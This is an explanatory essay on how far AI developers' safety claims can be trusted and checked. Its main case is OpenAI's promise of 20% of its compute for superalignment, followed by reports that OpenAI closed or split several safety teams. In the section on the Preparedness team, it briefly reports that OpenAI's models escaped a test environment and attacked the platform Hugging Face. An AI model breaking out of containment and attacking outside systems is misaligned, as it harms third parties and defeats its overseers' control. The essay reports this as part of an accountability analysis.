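# Safety claims by AI companies: how credible they are and how they can be checked

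## What a safety claim is, and what makes one checkable

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer that its models, practices or plans reduce some risk or keep it within bounds. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, routinely make such claims in launch announcements, testimony to legislators, job advertisements and the technical reports they publish with new models. Some of these claims are precise, but others are little more than a name, as when a company calls a team a safety team and leaves outsiders to work out what "safety" means.

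AI companies apply the word "safety" to teams, products and commitments. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team named Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In 2022, a start-up set out to train a model to operate every kind of software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) cites that phrase as an early example of calling something safer than the facts justified. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on product safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies signed later, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on how closely their public record matched their commitments.

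### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Most of the evidence that would settle a safety claim is held inside the company. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but its answers come from a model combined with filters, instructions and monitoring. The developer may also run other versions for its own staff or, with fewer safeguards, for selected customers. Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run the models, is even harder to observe. A chip supplier might know how many chips a company bought but not what share went to safety research. Evidence of how decisions were made is in minutes, internal messages and people's memories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor would need: model internals, training processes, the allocation of compute, governance records and interviews with staff, all of which are private by default.

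Published test results do not close the gap. The same authors argue that these results rarely include enough detail about the test conditions, how far the findings generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad ones. The gap will probably widen, since developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use and may publish less about misuse to avoid teaching people how to do it.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A developer that published everything would help anyone who wanted to steal its model or get round its filters, and companies already hold back details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent experts to see the private material under secure conditions and publish their conclusions, rather than full transparency. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models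 from outside, so they have some stake in that recommendation, but its premise that outsiders cannot see what they would need to see is hard to dispute.

### Safetywashing

If nobody can check what a company does, it can earn a reputation for safety without doing the work. In July 2022, Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" for this on LessWrong, an online forum where people had been discussing the risks of advanced AI for years. It means presenting work as safety work, or a company as safe, beyond what the facts support. A second forum post, in 2023, applied the idea to companies in more detail. For example, a company might choose whichever notion of safety is most convenient, or set up a safety team and feature it in publicity but give it little power.

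The word "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. The standard example of greenwashing is the hotel bathroom card that asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. Reusing towels does save water, and some hoteliers mean what they print, but the hotel also spends less on laundry. Safetywashing can also consist entirely of true statements. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes how a technology company can stress its product's good score on one measure and omit poor scores on related ones, a habit so common that few people would call it deception.

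The complaint is older than the term "safetywashing". Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, reported accusations of "ethics washing" against developers whose conduct outsiders could not compare with their published principles. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later used Scholl's term as the title of *Safetywashing*, their study of safety benchmarks.

The analogy is imperfect because safety, unlike carbon emissions, has no agreed unit of measurement. Ren and colleagues call the field poorly defined and inconsistently measured. A researcher who thinks the pressing danger lies in today's medical or hiring software, and who works on that, is doing safety work in any ordinary sense, but someone who worries mainly about human extinction may still accuse her of safetywashing. That accusation only expresses a disagreement about priorities. The charge is justified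 only if a company has made a definite claim and the facts fall short of it, and to establish that, someone must be able to compare the claim with the facts.

### Five questions

A claim is checkable if the claimant states what would make it false and someone other than the claimant can test it. This definition draws on a 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues, who defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and arguments. The outside tester is needed because some falsifiable claims can be tested only by the company that makes them. Brundage and colleagues listed claims a developer might make, ranging from a promise to follow data-usage rules that the company has specified to a promise to act "broadly" in line with society's interests. They thought claims about AI development were often too vague to assess using public information.

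Five questions separate the two ends of that list:

1. What exactly does the company promise?
2. By what measure?
3. By when?
4. Who can see the evidence?
5. What follows if the company breaks the promise?

The White House commitments show how much the exact wording of a promise matters. In one of them, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues had to turn this into four yes-or-no items before they could score companies on it, and no company had agreed to their reading of words such as "empowering". The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a signatory that never overtook the leaders had promised nothing about the models it built. In September, when eight more companies joined, the White House changed the wording to cover models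 more powerful than each company's own best.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes properties that a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence, which a test bears on only through a further argument. Its main case is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score shows that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have cited such scores as proof of graduate-level reasoning, but the test gives very little support for that claim. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote about claims of capability but say that their method extends to claims about risk, and "safe" is surely an abstraction of the same kind as "intelligent". A developer that reports how often its model refused a fixed set of harmful requests has evidence about refusals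 on that set, but needs a further argument to show that the model is safe.

Deadlines are easy to overlook, but without one, a company that has done nothing can always say it has not acted yet. The White House signatories promised to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but they set no date for completing any particular step. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report what it has done about each commitment six months after the signing.

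Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, just like a company with no security. The low average is therefore fairly good evidence that the public cannot tell how well the companies protect their weights, but it is poor evidence that they neglected security.

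The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and appointed nobody to monitor the signatories. A company can still treat its own promises as binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's revised safety policy, interprets Anthropic's account of its history as showing that soft commitments did real good while the company treated breaking them as a serious matter. It also concludes that the revision left "no commitments, only statements of intent". Whether or not that verdict is fair, the distinction is right, because a statement of intent gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to later.

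Here are the five questions applied to two sentences of the kind that developers publish.

| Question | "Safety is our top priority" | "We will publish a risk report before each release" |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company promise? | A ranking of its motives, and no act | A document, every time |
| By what measure? | None; spending, staffing and delayed launches could each give a different answer | The report exists or it does not; nothing about its contents |
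| By when? | No date | Before the release |
| Who can see the evidence? | Managers who know what they gave up for safety | Anyone can see whether a report appeared; only insiders can tell whether it is accurate |
| What follows from a breach? | Nothing, since nobody could demonstrate one | Embarrassment, and more only if a law or contract adds it |

The sentence about priorities may be sincere, but it can't be checked, because a sincere company and an insincere one could both publish it and never have to retract it. The promise of a report is much easier to check, but the company has not said how much a report must contain or what counts as a release. It is unclear, for example, whether a preview for a few customers or use by the company's own engineers would qualify.

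More importantly, a company could keep this promise to the letter and still release a dangerous model. The easier a claim is to check, the less it tends to cover, and people care about the broader question of whether the model is safe. Another risk is Goodhart's law, discussed by Rosenstock, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If regulators and journalists reward companies for publishing reports, companies will publish them but may not make their models any safer.

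### Costly signals

A claim that fails most of the five questions may still carry some information, since companies that mean it will sometimes behave differently from companies that don't. Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence brought into economics in 1973, deals with when such differences are worth trusting. In Spence's example, an employer cannot see how able an applicant is but can see her education, and can offer higher pay to people who have more of it. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), this sorts applicants correctly only if education is enough harder for the less able to obtain that pretending isn't worthwhile. The degree need not teach anything the job requires. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) traces the result to the premise that rational agents act only where they expect a net benefit, which is why signals can work even between parties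 who have no reason to trust one another.

A costly signal is an act that a company without the claimed intention would find too expensive to imitate. Biologists use the same idea. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is fit, because an unfit gazelle cannot do it. A poisonous frog advertises its poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can and do copy them. Rosenstock, who discusses both examples, compares statements of ethical principle to the frogs' colours. If two developers publish the same principles and only one means them, she sees no way to tell from the text which one does, because an observer cannot detect intentions. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about commercial developers in their 2026 paper, where they say that careful developers pay for their precautions while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less.

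Some arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. All the numbers here are invented. An outsider thinks it equally likely that a company will follow through on its safety promises and that it will not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The company then announces a safety team. Suppose that 90% of companies that will follow through announce such a team, and so do 75% of companies that will not, because teams are cheap and help with recruitment. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has the outsider multiply the odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

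0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 1, and the probability is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

Suppose the company instead accepts an outside audit with deep access to its records. Perhaps 60% of companies that will follow through would agree to this, and 10% of the others.

0.60 / 0.10 = 6, so the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability is 6 / 7, or about 86%.

Fewer companies in both groups accept an audit than announce a team, and four in ten of the good companies refuse one. That matters little, because an audit's value as evidence depends on the share of good companies that accept it divided by the share of bad companies that do. This ratio depends on how hard accepting is for a company with something to hide, so an audit can lose its value and still be called an audit. If a company may choose a friendly auditor and narrow the questions, so that 45% of the bad companies accept as well,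 the ratio drops to 1.33 and the outsider ends up 57% confident that the company is good, hardly more than after the announcement of a team.

We can also see from the same numbers why weak signals are so common. If a company announces no safety team, its probability falls from 50% to about 29% (0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4, and 0.4 / 1.4 is 0.29). Even an indifferent company therefore has a reason to set up a team, since lacking one would hurt it a good deal, although having one helps very little.

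Nobody knows the actual percentages for anything a real developer has done, and people who disagree about a company will disagree about the percentages too. The exercise is useful mainly because it shifts attention from how impressive an act looks to how much harder it would be for an insincere company than for a sincere one.

Costs come in several forms. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four:

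- tying one's hands, by promising something in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing or worse;
- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, such as large investments in facilities for testing models;
- installment costs, which fall due over time, such as continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the use of chips in data centres;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front and may later recover, such as research into models whose workings people can interpret.

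Including public promises on this list is compatible with Rosenstock's view that bare declarations signal nothing. A promise constrains a company only if outsiders can see when the company has broken it and are willing to penalize it. To meet those conditions, the promise has to do reasonably well on the five questions. A declaration such as "Safety is our top priority" doesn't constrain a company.

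Expensive signals have limits too. Rosenstock warns that they may be incompatible with competitive success, in which case firms that send them could lose ground to firms that don't. An honest developer with little money may also look worse than a rich, careless one.

### Four routes to the evidence

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have for years built structured arguments that link a safety claim to its evidence. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" (Brundage et al., 2020) did much to make verifiable claims a research subject in AI. It grew out of a workshop in April 2019, and its lead author then worked at OpenAI, one of the companies whose claims the proposals would have exposed to scrutiny. The paper points out that passengers trust an aeroplane because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of the manufacturer's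 publicity about safety. It recommends ten mechanisms for AI. Some are institutional, such as outside auditing, rewards for people who find flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Others involve software, such as audit trails, or hardware, such as precise accounting of the computing power that a single project uses. Much of this is tentative. On auditing, the paper asks only for a task force to study the options. It also concedes that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

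For most claims, the evidence can reach an outsider by four routes. The easiest to use is public documents, which include safety frameworks that set out developers' policies on dangerous capabilities, system cards that report on a new model's tests and risks, blog posts, and research papers. Anyone can read them and compare one year's version with the next. But the company chooses what to include, and Wang and colleagues' zeros for security show how little an outsider can conclude from an omission.

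Employees see things that company documents leave out, such as whether a team got the resources the company announced. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that staff can play an important part in identifying unsafe practices, but only if they know enough about what the rest of the company is building, they feel able to speak, and managers take them seriously. An employee's account is also one person's view, and the company's confidentiality rules may keep others from confirming or correcting it.

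Outsiders with access, such as auditors and specialist testers, can examine private material without relying on the firm as an employee does, but the value of their findings depends on the terms of access. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that developers usually grant access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

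The law is the only route that does not need the company's consent. Legislators can require disclosures and penalize false ones, and courts and regulators can compel a company to hand over documents it would never have published. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that the European Union's data protection regulation had changed developers' incentives by penalizing poor privacy protection. But legal proceedings are slow and often start after the harm is done. They also need a specific claim to test. A court could establish whether a company published a report before a given launch, but would struggle to establish what the company's top priority was.

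## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, it also promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team would work on. Unlike "Safety is our top priority", this promise specified an amount and a period of years, so it seemed possible to check. By May 2024 the team had been disbanded, and people who knew its work were telling a reporter that it had never received close to a fifth. OpenAI replied that summer that the promise was never made to one team and that the company was keeping it. The original wording was vague enough that both sides could be partly right.

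### What OpenAI announced

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and a superintelligence is a system much smarter than any person. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), existing alignment methods depend on people supervising the model, which they will not be able to do reliably once it is much smarter than they are. The company gave itself four years to find better methods. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead a team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one and then have it work on aligning more capable systems.

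The plan needed a great deal of computing power, probably more towards the end. In an interview later in July 2023 with Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said that no current method was ready to run at scale. He said that once the automated researcher existed, the team would want to use enormous amounts of compute to run it.

OpenAI stated the 20% promise twice in the announcement. After introducing the team, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse.

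The first paragraph of the announcement suggested that the team would get the compute. In a podcast interview that July, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike gave both versions, saying the 20% would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was more exact with Wiblin, saying that the 20% was a share of all the compute OpenAI had available or on order at the time, and that it was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Another team that was good at scaling up methods might end up using a lot of it.

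Wiblin also asked Leike about a point some people had already raised, that a fifth of the compute secured by 2023 might look small compared with what OpenAI would have later. Leike didn't dispute this. He thought the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and said the new amount was a lot more than three times as much. He gave no figure for either.

Shorter versions of the promise often left out these qualifications. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give over 20% of its computational resources to the project, and the South China Morning Post described the project as taking a fifth of the company's compute power. Many people therefore thought OpenAI had promised much more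 than it had in writing.

Leike told Wiblin that the promise showed OpenAI was serious, because nobody had forced the company to make it. That seems too generous. Making the promise in July 2023 required little of OpenAI and probably helped with hiring, since the announcement also advertised for researchers. Keeping it would be harder, because the alignment researchers and others in the company would repeatedly want the same processors, and outsiders had no way to see whether OpenAI kept its word.

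### The resignations and the closure

The team had about 25 members by the end. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. By then it had lost much of its standing inside the company. In November the board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever's vote. Staff rebelled and Altman was back within days. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, according to Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune magazine, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

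Sutskever and Leike both announced their departures in mid-May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI's artificial general intelligence (AGI, a single system as capable as a person in every area) would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike criticized the company in posts on 17 May. He said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled for compute, but he didn't say how large the shortfall was.

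Bloomberg reported on the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people building new models may have more influence over those models. Holmes considered this argument in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but also thought that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. OpenAI has since closed or split other safety teams. Dissolving this team also removed the one group that could have said each year whether the promised compute was arriving.

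### The evidence that the compute never came

Kahn published his investigation four days after Leike's posts. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never allocated the promised compute. The team instead got a much smaller amount through the ordinary company budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra processors for new projects between budget meetings, but the sources said that senior staff routinely turned down the team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

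Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One disagreed and said the shortage went back to the team's beginnings. If that person is right, OpenAI was underfunding the work within weeks or months of making the promise, and the boardroom fight explains little. The majority's account also reflects badly on OpenAI, because it means the company's public commitment depended in practice on one man's standing with his colleagues.

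All of these sources were anonymous. They feared losing their jobs or the OpenAI shares they had already earned, which the company's exit agreements allowed it to take back from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Readers can't check what unnamed sources saw or whether they hold grudges, and members of a team that kept losing budget arguments would have an obvious grievance. Still, these people thought they were risking money or a job by talking, their accounts mostly agreed, and Leike had complained of a shortage under his own name. But only the anonymous sources described how large the shortage was.

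Fortune's headline, which said that OpenAI "never delivered", also goes further than what the sources confirmed. They agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. But the promise ran for four years, and an even schedule would have given the team only a little more than a fifth of the promised compute after ten months.

The refusals are more damaging to OpenAI than the low total. The company could have defended low compute use in the first year by saying that the researchers had nothing ready to run at scale, as Leike himself had said. It is harder to defend turning away researchers who had experiments to run and were far below the promised amount. According to one source, the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike had told Wiblin that he was "pretty confident" of getting more than the 20% if he could show a good plan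 for using it.

Almost two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Techzine's summary, *OpenAI CEO under fire*, four employees said that the team's share of compute had come to between 1% and 2%. The investigation drew partly on memos that OpenAI staff had compiled about Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

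The investigation as a whole drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, but Techzine attributes the 1–2% figure to the four employees, whom it does not name, and not to any document. Some of the four may have already spoken to Kahn, so they cannot be assumed to be additional to his half-dozen sources.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. In the letter, from the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked whether the company would honour its commitment on compute. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research; if not, they wanted the actual percentage. They left out the words "secured to date", which made it easier for OpenAI to answer without explaining what the 20% was a share of.

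Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company also maintained that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not one team. Altman posted much the same the next day. He began "as we said last july" and promised "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

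OpenAI has a fair case that it did not promise the compute to the Superalignment team alone. Its July 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same thing about ten months before Kahn's sources accused OpenAI of breaking its word. The announcement's opening paragraph suggested otherwise, but the fuller sentence further down should count for more.

OpenAI's 2024 description of what the compute was for doesn't match its 2023 announcement. In 2023 the 20% was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had listed the safety of current models separately. Leike made the same distinction when he spoke to Wiblin, and he didn't count fixing jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) or monitoring for abuse as superintelligence alignment. The 2024 wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", covers all of this work. A filter that checks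 every ChatGPT conversation for abuse could use a lot of processing, and OpenAI could count it under that wording. It would be useful work, but OpenAI would need to do much of it anyway to run the product, and it wouldn't help anyone control a superintelligence.

The change of purpose fits what Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written in response to Leike's resignation. By Kahn's account, they intended to emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical approaches to future ones. That may have been the right priority, but OpenAI should have said that it had also changed its promise. Instead, it presented the broader version as what it had meant all along.

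The deadline also became vaguer, changing from "over the next four years", which ended in July 2027, to "over multiple years", which has no particular end. The senators had asked for steps or a percentage, but Kwon's passage on compute gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. The company also did not claim that the Superalignment team had received a large share, so its answer is compatible with what the anonymous sources said about the team.

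### How much is a fifth?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with most of it in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these are. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by mid-2023, then used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. Each percentage below is a share of all the compute used in that year.

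| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first 100 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| The same fifth, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 processors, reserved for all four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
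| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |

The third row is there because OpenAI never said whether "compute" meant an amount of processing, which is gone after use, or the processors themselves, which keep working. If the 2023 processors can deliver 100 units every year, a fifth of them will deliver 20 units every year.

The most generous reading gives fifteen times as much compute as the narrowest. I think the announcement rules out the last row, because that reading would make "secured to date" meaningless. The other three rows all fit the text. But the last row is roughly what a person would expect after hearing "20% of OpenAI's compute".

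The team existed for only about ten months, all in the first year. If the reported 1–2% is a share of all the compute OpenAI used in that time, the team was getting 1 or 2 units a year. That is 5–10% of what either of the two larger readings required, and 20–40% of what the narrow reading required if the compute was spread evenly over the years. On the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year, OpenAI was fully on track.

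Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the 1–2% is a percentage of. Techzine compares it with a promise of 20% of "the computing capacity", without giving a date. If OpenAI was using compute at a rate of 200 units a year when the employees made their estimate, 1–2% would be 2–4 units a year, not far below the 5 of an even schedule. If it was using 100 units a year and the employees counted only research compute, which we might suppose was half the total, 1–2% would be 0.5–1 unit a year. The figure also covers only one team. OpenAI could have used more compute for superintelligence alignment elsewhere, though none of the published accounts mentions this.

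Comparing "20% promised" with "1–2% delivered" can also mislead, because a company could keep the narrow promise in full and still fall within the reported range. In the table's first two rows, OpenAI keeps its promise by delivering 20 of the 1,500 units it uses over four years, or 1.3%. This explanation works only if compute grew as fast as the table assumes and the reported percentage was of all compute over the whole period.

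I think OpenAI probably broke the promise as most people understood it, and gave far too little compute to the team it had used to advertise the promise. It may not have broken the promise as written, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and the literal wording allows the company to use nearly all of the promised compute in the last few months.

### A promise someone could have checked

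OpenAI could have avoided most of this with a longer sentence. For example:

> By 5 July 2027, we will use a fifth of our processor-hours for research into controlling AI systems more capable than people. We will calculate that fifth from the processor-hours available over four years from the chips we held or had on order on 5 July 2023. We will use at least a tenth of the promised hours each year, and an outside accountant will publish our progress every July.

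This wording specifies the denominator, the schedule and what counts as safety work, and it has an accountant check the result (a real version would name the firm). In the table's units, it requires 80 in total, with at least 8 each year. If OpenAI had worded its promise this way, providing only 1 or 2 units in the first year would clearly have broken it by July 2024, unless other teams had made up the difference. The senators could also have read the accountant's figure instead of asking for one.

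Some disputes would remain over projects that may serve both alignment and the product, such as making models follow instructions more reliably, and the accountant would need a rule for counting them. A new chip also does as much computation in an hour as an old one does in several, so a company could meet a target set in processor-hours by using its oldest chips. Measuring computation instead of hours would mostly fix that.

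OpenAI might have objected that a fixed yearly minimum wastes processors when the researchers have nothing worth running. That worry is reasonable, especially early on, and setting a low yearly minimum with a firm overall total is one way to address it. The company could also have let the team use its share without asking permission each time from executives who had other uses for the chips. Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection, because an auditor with access to the compute records could confirm the percentage without publishing OpenAI's total compute, which rivals would like to know.

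## Safety teams closed or split, and who can stop a release

The Superalignment team had about 25 members and two well-known leaders, but by several accounts it could not get enough processors. The existence of a safety team therefore shows only that a company pays some people to work on something it calls safety, not how much they can spend, which models they can examine before release, or whether anyone has to act when they find a problem.

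The number of people working on safety at a company shows little about how many of them study catastrophic risks. Lopatto and Field reported for The Verge on testimony that Zico Kolter gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs a safety committee on OpenAI's board, said about 200 people worked on safety at the company. Some of them build guardrails and run evaluations. Others train models to follow human values, write the document describing how models should behave, or carry out investigations. Much of this is ordinary work for a popular chatbot.

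Closing a team is just as ambiguous. The work may continue elsewhere with the same people and budget, or it may quietly stop.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The team dates from 2023, when OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three groups: Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models and Preparedness would assess their safety.

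In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock-market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. But a spokesperson then said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to the full statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. All reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, when TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

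In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate risks, but the accounts differ over whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's statement leaves this largely unclear, because it names their manager but no head of Preparedness. The previous head, Dylan Scandinaro, joined from Anthropic in February. He now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. In May, Kolter still listed Preparedness as a separate group.

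Something evidently changed between May and August. OpenAI's denial is fair if the three leads share staff, a budget and a joint assessment of each model, but if they share only a manager, the Financial Times was right in substance and the team exists in name only. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying who runs Preparedness, how many people work in it and what they produce together.

The denial weakens one criticism, TNW's claim that no single team now held "the whole picture". Jain can presumably combine the three assessments, though she is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work and may have little time to do so.

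TNW also stressed that the reported closure came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and shortly before the company slowed work on a model with dangerous hacking abilities. TNW said that under the old structure "a named team owned that call". OpenAI's own rules describe this somewhat differently. The Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities count as dangerous, gives the decision to a Safety Advisory Group, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

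So even if OpenAI did disband the team, it did not necessarily remove the people who decide on releases, though they would still need good assessments to decide well. Not For Private Gain also says that in May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy to comply with California and EU rules, which does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibility. OpenAI risks penalties under California law for breaking the narrower policy.

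### One team or separate leads

A single team can hold every risk to the same standard. Separate leads may come to apply different standards. One might give a warning when a model can do half the steps of an attack, while another waits until it can do them all. Nobody would notice the difference unless someone compared their work.

Some dangers also involve more than one subject. A cybersecurity lead will mostly ask whether criminals could use a model to break into computers, while a self-improvement lead will ask how much AI research it could do on its own. If a model hacks its way out of its test environment, that is relevant to both leads, and each could reasonably assume that the other was dealing with it. A team responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole would be responsible for this danger too.

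An assessor inside a product group depends for promotion and goodwill on colleagues who want to launch. A separate team can report bad news without having to work alongside the people whose launch it has delayed. Outsiders can also track a separate team more easily, since they can ask whether it still exists and who runs it.

The case for separate leads is mainly about knowledge. Judging whether a model could help make a pathogen takes quite different expertise from judging whether it could attack a bank. A biologist who works beside the engineers may hear about a worrying result months before launch and get them to change the training, whereas a central team might only see the finished model. TNW's article is mostly critical of OpenAI but includes this argument, noting that warnings sent to a central function may end up "filed rather than acted on" and that many security organisations have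 moved specialists into the teams that build things. Superalignment's trouble getting processors also shows that being a separate team is of little use by itself.

A company could do both by placing specialists next to the engineers and keeping a small central group that sets the thresholds and writes a single assessment of how the risks combine. OpenAI's new arrangement might turn out to be roughly this. Its future system cards will provide some evidence. Three separate chapters with no joint judgement would suggest that nobody is assessing the risks together.

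### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI had already closed other teams. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage is the lead author of the 2020 and 2026 papers on verifying developers' claims discussed above. In his farewell post he said that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready, and neither was the world. His team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist, the others joined various teams, and he was helping to hand some projects to a new group, Mission Alignment.

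OpenAI's mission alignment team lasted about 16 months. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. By February 2026 OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. OpenAI called this a routine reshuffle and said the staff would do similar work in other groups. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, which puts the number of staff at six or seven, reports that OpenAI did not name those groups.

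It isn't clear that Mission Alignment was a safety team. Platformer says that its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. But *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own description of the team's focus, which was making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That description suggests engineers and experiments. If Platformer's account is closer to what the seven people did, OpenAI lost little safety work by closing the team, and its description had exaggerated the team's role in safety.

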